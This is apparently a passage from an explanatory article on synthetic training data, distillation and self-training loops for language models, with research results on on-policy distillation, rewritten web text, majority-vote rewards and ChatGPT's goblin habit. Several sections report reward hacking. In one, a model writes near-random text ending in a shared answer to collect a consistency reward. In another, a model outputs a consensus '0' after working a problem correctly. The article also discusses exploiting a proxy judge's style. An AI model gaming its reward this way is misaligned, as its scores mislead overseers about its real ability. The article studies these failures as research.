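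No single experiment separates these causes, but one comparison offers some evidence about the effect of the amount of data. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 87 per cent on mathematics problems, close to the 91 per cent scored by a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 37 per cent, compared with 83 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was far behind on both. A few examples may be enough to bring out what a large model can already do, while small models and hard problems may need many more. The comparison is loose because the two sets of models had different teachers and each AIME contains only 15 problems.

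DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could find these methods without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size. Early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models had produced no meaningful gains. Small models appear to learn long chains of reasoning more easily from examples than by trial and error.

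The advantage of distillation varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across four tests, against 58.45 for the one trained only with reinforcement learning. In a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91.

A developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which other researchers made by applying reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It scored 79.7 per cent on AIME 2024, almost equal to R1's 79.8. The final gain on this one test came from new practice with checked answers, not from more text from R1.

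DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Their results support the first claim, but the second is a forecast.

### Letting the student write

A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 per cent chance on each line of making a mistake the teacher would not make, a 100-line solution has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. After such a mistake, the student must continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

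In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher rates every token. A common loss is

$$L_{on} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. Training then makes the student less likely to produce that token. Checking only the final answer yields one score for the whole attempt, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token, even when the student never reaches a right answer.

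The student generates all the text in this kind of training, but the loop is not closed, because the teacher stays fixed. Li and colleagues therefore count a fixed teacher as an external signal.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. A student model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent in about 1,800 hours. Those hours do not include training the teacher, so the method is an efficient way to pass on an ability that another model already has.

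### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

Synthetic data are harder to use in pre-training than in later stages, because the model has no earlier training to build on. Developers mainly produce such data by having a model rewrite human documents or write new text on a given topic, often in the style of a textbook. Rewriting starts from a human source, whereas new text depends on the generating model's knowledge, including any errors in it.

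Microsoft's phi models made the textbook approach well known. The first, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023), had 1.3 billion parameters. It trained on 6 billion tokens of filtered web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5, and it solved 50.6 per cent of the short programming tasks in the HumanEval test. Later versions used more kinds of human text. According to Vu and colleagues, phi-1.5 combined synthetic textbooks with code and programming questions from the web, and phi-2 added filtered pages from Common Crawl.

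Maini and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known rewriting method, WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's or as questions and answers, then trained new models on both the original and rewritten pages. They reported that pre-training became about three times faster. But Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, cite a study in which models that continued their pre-training on WRAP's data soon stopped improving.

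Kang and colleagues wanted to settle such disagreements by testing both approaches under the same conditions. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced the synthetic text. For the textbooks, it received keywords and outlines from web pages and wrote chapters of about 450 tokens. The researchers then measured each new model's loss on human text from a wide range of sources. For models with 1 billion parameters, the results compared with ordinary web text as follows:

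| Synthetic share | Rewritten web pages | Generated textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Much better | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | About as good as with 33% | Worse |
| 100% | No clear improvement | Much worse |

Models trained on large datasets reached a given loss five to ten times faster with a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text than with web text alone. The best share of rewritten text varied with model and dataset size but tended towards 30 per cent. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, an open pre-training dataset, has a similar share of synthetic text, at 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens.

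Kang and colleagues found no degradation from rewritten text at any scale they consider foreseeable, but the textbook mixtures showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. They ran only one round of training on synthetic data, so the results do not show what happens when each model generates the textbooks for the next.

Choosing better pages might also produce part of the speed-up, since the web text in the comparison was unfiltered and Kang and colleagues liken high-quality rewriting to aggressive filtering. Generating the synthetic text also takes computing power, which reduces the benefit of the speed-up. The advantage may be smaller for frontier models. When the dataset was kept at 50 billion tokens, larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well, and adding textbooks appeared to help them less.

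Text from larger generators was also not reliably more useful than text from models with about 8 billion parameters. If the gains came mainly from the generator's superior knowledge, a stronger generator should produce better data. The finding fits better with the idea that rewriting makes the information in human documents easier to learn.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports an experiment in which rewriting training documents helped a model remember more of the facts in them. The company trained one version of the model on the same factual documents ten times and another on ten different rewritings of them, once each. The rewriting was not meant to add any facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the first version answered 23.8 per cent of questions correctly and the second answered 28.9 per cent.

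The largest claims are for BeyondWeb, a rewriting method that the company DatologyAI presented in 2025. DatologyAI reported training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. Across 14 tests, models trained with BeyondWeb scored up to 5.1 percentage points higher than models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks and stories. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

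Results like these bear indirectly on the frontier. If good human text is scarce, a developer who extracts more from each page can train a better model on the same pages. But most of the evidence comes from small models, and a faster fall in loss on human text shows more efficient learning from people rather than an ability that people lack.

### When a student does better than its teacher

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) claims that a student can surpass its teacher. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and learned from a mixture that was 40 per cent newly generated text and 15 per cent rewritten web text. The rest was web pages, code and material such as books. GPT-4o, which Microsoft's researchers describe as its teacher, was ahead on some tests and behind on others:

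| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 also did better than GPT-4o on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after its developers had collected the training data, so it had not simply memorised the problems. It scored very low on factual questions, partly because its developers trained it to decline when unsure. Kang and colleagues note that the developers acknowledge weak factual grounding as a risk of this kind of synthetic data.

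These results show that a student can beat its teacher at particular tasks. Phi-4's developers started from human-written passages and questions, compared several answers to the same question to find reliable ones, and ran code to see whether it worked, so the results do not show that unselected outputs from GPT-4o would have been enough.

Selecting among a model's outputs can help even when nobody knows the right answer. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems on a single attempt, but its most common answer over many attempts was right 86.7 per cent of the time. A student model trained to give those common answers on its first attempt could beat R1's single attempts, though not R1's most common answer over many attempts, so whether it has surpassed its teacher depends on how much computation each is allowed.

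A model that averages over several teachers can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on online chess games between players rated up to 1,000. At a low sampling temperature, the model played at about 1,500. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95 per cent of the available points.

To see how this can happen, suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A model that imitates all three equally has the distribution

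$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i(y \mid x)$$

It plays the best move with a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake with a probability of 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it is therefore no better than the players. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable move, which is now the best one:

| Temperature | Best move, if the players' mistakes differ | Best move, if they all make the same mistake |
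|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 12% |

The last column shows why the method needs diverse errors. If all three players make the same mistake, its probability in the mixture is 60 per cent, and a low temperature makes the model repeat it almost every time. The same would happen with a model of any one of these players. Zhang and colleagues proved that low-temperature sampling can lift a model above every expert it learned from, provided that the experts' errors cancel out. Their model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, a result they attribute to less variety in the data.

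This result refutes the idea that imitation can never produce a player better than those imitated, since the model learned only from human games and no verifier chose the good moves. However, the gain happens only once. The first model's low-temperature games would contain mostly the same move in each position, so a second model trained on them would have no independent errors left to average out. It would need new players, search or the results of games to improve further. The first model surpassed the players it learned from, but its rating of 1,500 is still far below that of strong human players.

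A student model can also learn different skills from different teachers. If one teacher scores 90 per cent in mathematics and 50 per cent in programming, and another scores the reverse, a student that learns each subject from the better teacher could score 90 per cent in both. It would then be better overall than either teacher without beating the better teacher in either subject.

### What developers disclose

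Some developers now use this last method to build their leading models. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (December 2025) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and programming. The specialists then generated training data for a single general model, which came close to their performance, and further reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 tasks for the model to practise using tools.

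Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) describes combining several specialist teachers through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher for the relevant field rates each token. Li and colleagues cite the report as an example of training with a stable reference.

In these systems, distillation helps build a better model, rather than only a cheaper copy of an existing one. But it mainly combines what the specialist models learned into one model. New abilities come from reinforcement learning, applied either to the specialists before distillation or to the combined model afterwards.

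Other disclosures are less specific. Kang and colleagues report that Meta described a stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Vu and colleagues found that technical reports published after 2023 generally stopped listing the sources of training data, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits. Even a full list would show only how much synthetic text was used. To measure its contribution, a developer would have to train a comparable model without it, which is expensive at frontier scale.

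## Loops in which the model judges itself

In filtered self-training and distillation, something outside the model being trained, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a fixed teacher, determines what it learns from. The ceiling claim looks strongest when a developer has none of these and the model has to grade its own answers. Developers have a practical reason to try this anyway because, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a system meant to exceed human ability will eventually have to train on problems whose answers no person knows.

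The data processing inequality rules out new facts about the world in such a loop, but a model can still get better at using the information it has. It may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one, or find an answer over repeated attempts that it seldom gives on the first. Training on these answers can then make the model give them more often. Experiments have found such gains, but they usually level off after a few rounds and often turn into losses in longer runs.

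### The gap between writing and checking

A pupil who cannot solve a sudoku may still notice that a finished grid has two 3s in one row. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether language models have a similar advantage when they check their own work. In their framework, a model *f* writes many answers, a model *g* scores them, and the developer gives more weight to answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting rise in average quality:

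$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Here *J* is the expected score on the task, and $f[w_g]$ is the distribution of *f*'s answers after weighting by *g*'s scores. When a model judges itself, *f* and *g* are the same.

Suppose a model is right on 40 per cent of its attempts at a problem. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of the kept answers are right. The gap between this and the original 40 per cent is 17 percentage points.

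Song and colleagues set three conditions for a round of self-training to help. The answers must vary in quality, because otherwise there are no better ones to select. The scores must tend to favour the better answers. The updated model must reproduce the selected answers closely, since any shortfall reduces the gain.

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 was right 41 per cent of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that never learned a fact has little basis for checking an answer about it.

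On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the same filtering raised that model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, even though checking a grid takes much less work than filling one in. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' pre-training data probably included examples of checking mathematics but not sudoku. So a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

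The smallest models could not improve themselves on mathematics problems either. For larger ones, the researchers calculated a relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room left for improvement. This gap grew with the computing power used in pre-training, at least when the judge explained its reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10. Every model gave its own answers a 10 more often than any other score. Scores that are far too generous can still be useful if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

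### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe this kind of gain as sharpening, which means shifting a model towards answers with a high self-reward. A self-reward is any score calculated from the model alone. Their theory uses the log-probability that the original model gives to a whole answer:

$$r_{self}(y \mid x) = \log π_{base}(y \mid x)$$

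A model needs training to give its own most probable answer because it generates answers one token at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of its answers begin with A and split evenly among three continuations, while 40 per cent begin with B and all continue the same way. Picking the most probable token at each step produces an A answer, which has a probability of 20 per cent, and misses the B answer, which has a probability of 40 per cent. When answers are long, finding the most probable one can take an impractical amount of searching, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

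The simplest remedy is to sample *N* answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune the model on it. Huang and colleagues call a new model $\hat{π}$ sharpened, within tolerances ε and δ, if

$$P_x\big[\hat{π}(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-δ\big] \ge 1-ε$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the original model's most probable answer. In other words, the new model gives that answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. Once the probability is above one half, picking the most probable token at each step is certain to find it.

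This requires the original model to produce its best answer reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure that with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{cov} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{π_{base}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the best answer always has a probability of 2 per cent, the coefficient is 50, and 100 samples have an 87 per cent chance of including it. If the probability is one in a million, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples from the original model and evaluates the samples needs, in the worst case, at least a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new answers can sometimes work with fewer samples.

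The theorems are about finding the most probable answer, which may be wrong, so experiments are needed to show whether it tends to be right. Huang and colleagues compared seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved performance, so training could preserve at least part of the benefit. A second round would help much less, because perfect sharpening doesn't change which answer is most probable.

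### What majority voting reinforces

Agreement is another common self-reward. The model answers a question several times, and the developer treats the most common answer as correct. If there are only two possible answers and each of *N* independent samples is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

for odd *N*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and notes that *P* approaches 1 as *N* grows, provided that *p* is above one half.

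With five samples and a 60 per cent chance of being right, the probabilities of three, four and five right answers are 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 per cent, which add up to about 68 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time. If training made each single answer exactly as accurate as the vote, repeated rounds would give these results:

| Round | Model starts out favouring the right answer | Model starts out favouring the wrong answer |
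|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Voting therefore makes both correct beliefs and errors permanent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, in reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement with the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right.

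Average accuracy can still rise a good deal. Suppose a model starts with a 60 per cent chance of being right on 70 per cent of questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest. Its average accuracy rises from 54 per cent towards 70 per cent as voting and training continue. In the collapsing frequency table described earlier, by contrast, chance decides which answer survives, so average accuracy stays where it started.

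In this calculation, accuracy cannot pass 70 per cent because the vote does not change which answer the model favours. A real model might do better if practice on some questions taught it a method that corrected its answers to others. Song and colleagues consider this possible but did not observe it. When their models improved more than the gap predicted, the extra gain came from putting answers in the required format.

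### How long the gains last

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds of self-training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models stopped improving about as quickly as the smaller ones. Song and colleagues report that earlier work had found the same pattern, including Yuan and others' 2024 study of self-rewarding language models, which judge their own responses.

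The models' answers also became less varied. After self-training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to find a right answer when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that it failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Filtering by the model's own judgments can remove unusual solutions that a better verifier could have used later.

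Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting in a much longer reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

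At its best, this training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, MATH and past AIME problems, it matched reinforcement learning with the real answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the accuracy achieved with real answers. Performance there peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with the real answers kept improving slowly.

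The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, so its 32 answers always agreed and earned the full reward. Similar failures appeared on the easier MATH set after more than two passes through the data. The loss of variety resembles model collapse, but it came from a reward that consistency alone could satisfy and had little to do with finite samples.

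Holding back 1 per cent of DAPO, with its real answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Those answers were an external signal, even though the model never trained on them. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the failure. The researchers could pick these problems without real answers by choosing the ones on which the model's answers agreed most often. On such problems, the model's most common answer is more likely to be right.

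When the set of problems is small, accuracy can level off without collapsing. This happened when Shafayat and colleagues applied the same method to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, again without real answers. They think the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which the reward no longer pushed it to change. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the votes are still split.

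Other experiments suggest that the large gains are not typical. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on both MATH and a version of DAPO. One model trained by majority voting worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, because that answer had become the consensus. Another model, rewarded for low entropy (a sign of confidence), ended up repeating a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

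*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared several models in prolonged training. When the reward came from majority voting, training stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was based on its certainty about each token. A general model of the same size failed on science questions under both rewards.

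The successful runs used Qwen2.5-Math models, which were already specialised in mathematics. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works, and some reported gains may come from test problems in the training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness. Doubling one such model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that other models could improve as much.

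Some systems also write their own problems. In SeRL (2025), a model generates new instructions, answers each one several times and gets a reward for answers that match the majority. The stated aim is to make a single answer as accurate as a vote over many, which is more modest than unlimited improvement. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model writes and solves programming problems, but Shafayat and colleagues note that a code executor checks the solutions. Because the executor provides an external signal, the system's success does not show what a closed loop can do.

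### Fixed judges and changing ones

Shafayat and colleagues also tried having the original model vote on every problem before training began, then used the resulting answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and performed about as well as it did with continually updated votes.

Fixed labels remove the easiest way for a model to earn rewards without solving the problems. If 2 per cent of the stored answers are "0", a model that answers "0" to everything is rewarded on 2 per cent of the problems. With updated votes, it is rewarded on all of them. Fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, and longer training will teach the new model to repeat them.

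A frozen judge, which Li and colleagues count as an external signal, can restore information that the current model has lost. A frozen copy of the original model can prevent drift, but it cannot add information about the world that the original lacked. A frozen judge that learned from other data can add such information, as a teacher does in distillation.

Li and colleagues' judge shows what can happen without such an anchor. They trained it to decide whether a chatbot's responses met the user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its verdicts from the previous round. It accepted fewer responses after each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses had not changed.

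The judge's criticisms looked reasonable at every round, so someone who read only the latest ones might not have noticed that it had become stricter. In a self-training loop, it would eventually have left almost nothing to train on. Li and colleagues present the case as an example of the information loss that the data processing inequality predicts, but the inequality doesn't explain why the judge became stricter rather than more lenient. They describe the work as ongoing and give no acceptance rates.

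Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that neither a trained verifier nor a fixed proxy, such as a simple scoring rule, can make self-improvement work in open-ended subjects. He writes that the verifier will collapse like any other model, and that the model being trained will learn to exploit the proxy. He makes an exception for subjects in which a formal, executable system defines the truth, as the rules of a game do.

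The drifting judge and the updated votes support his prediction about verifiers that learn from their own outputs. But a trained verifier won't necessarily degrade, because a developer can stop training it and keep it fixed. His theorem about entropy decay concerns models that retrain on their own samples, so it does not apply to a judge with fixed parameters.

Evidence also supports his warning about fixed proxies. Li and colleagues' mathematics judge, described earlier, learned to recognise the length and style of correct solutions, so a model trained to score well with it could have raised its score by copying that length and style. But training on a proxy can improve a model a lot before the model starts to exploit it, and developers can stop in time if they have an independent measure of progress.

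Zenil also sets the standard too high when he says that AlphaZero-style self-improvement needs a perfect verifier. Li and colleagues had one judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of requirements. It gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24 per cent of the responses. A model trained by reinforcement learning with this judge still did well on new kinds of task. Random errors tend to cancel over many examples, unlike a consistent bias, which pushes the model in the same direction every time.

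### ChatGPT's goblins

When ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often, some commentators called the habit a symptom of model collapse. As described earlier, OpenAI attributed it to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality and to the later reuse of the model's answers as training data. The habit would count as collapse in the usual sense only if that reuse had been the main cause.

The evidence that the reward started the habit is good. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The reward's preference for answers with these creatures, noted earlier, also supports this explanation.

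The habit spread beyond that personality even before anyone reused the answers. During reinforcement learning, the reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

Recycled answers may have carried the habit into GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained goblins and gremlins, and the researchers also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company may not have removed the faulty reward in time.

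The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the case as a faulty reward followed by a feedback loop. That description fits this evidence better than "model collapse" does. Rare items disappeared in the collapse experiments, whereas here a reward made a rare word common, and reusing the answers probably reinforced it.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Making these changes together was a sensible way to fix the product, but it makes their effects hard to separate. To measure the contribution of recycled answers, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models without the faulty reward, one with the goblin examples in its fine-tuning data and one without.
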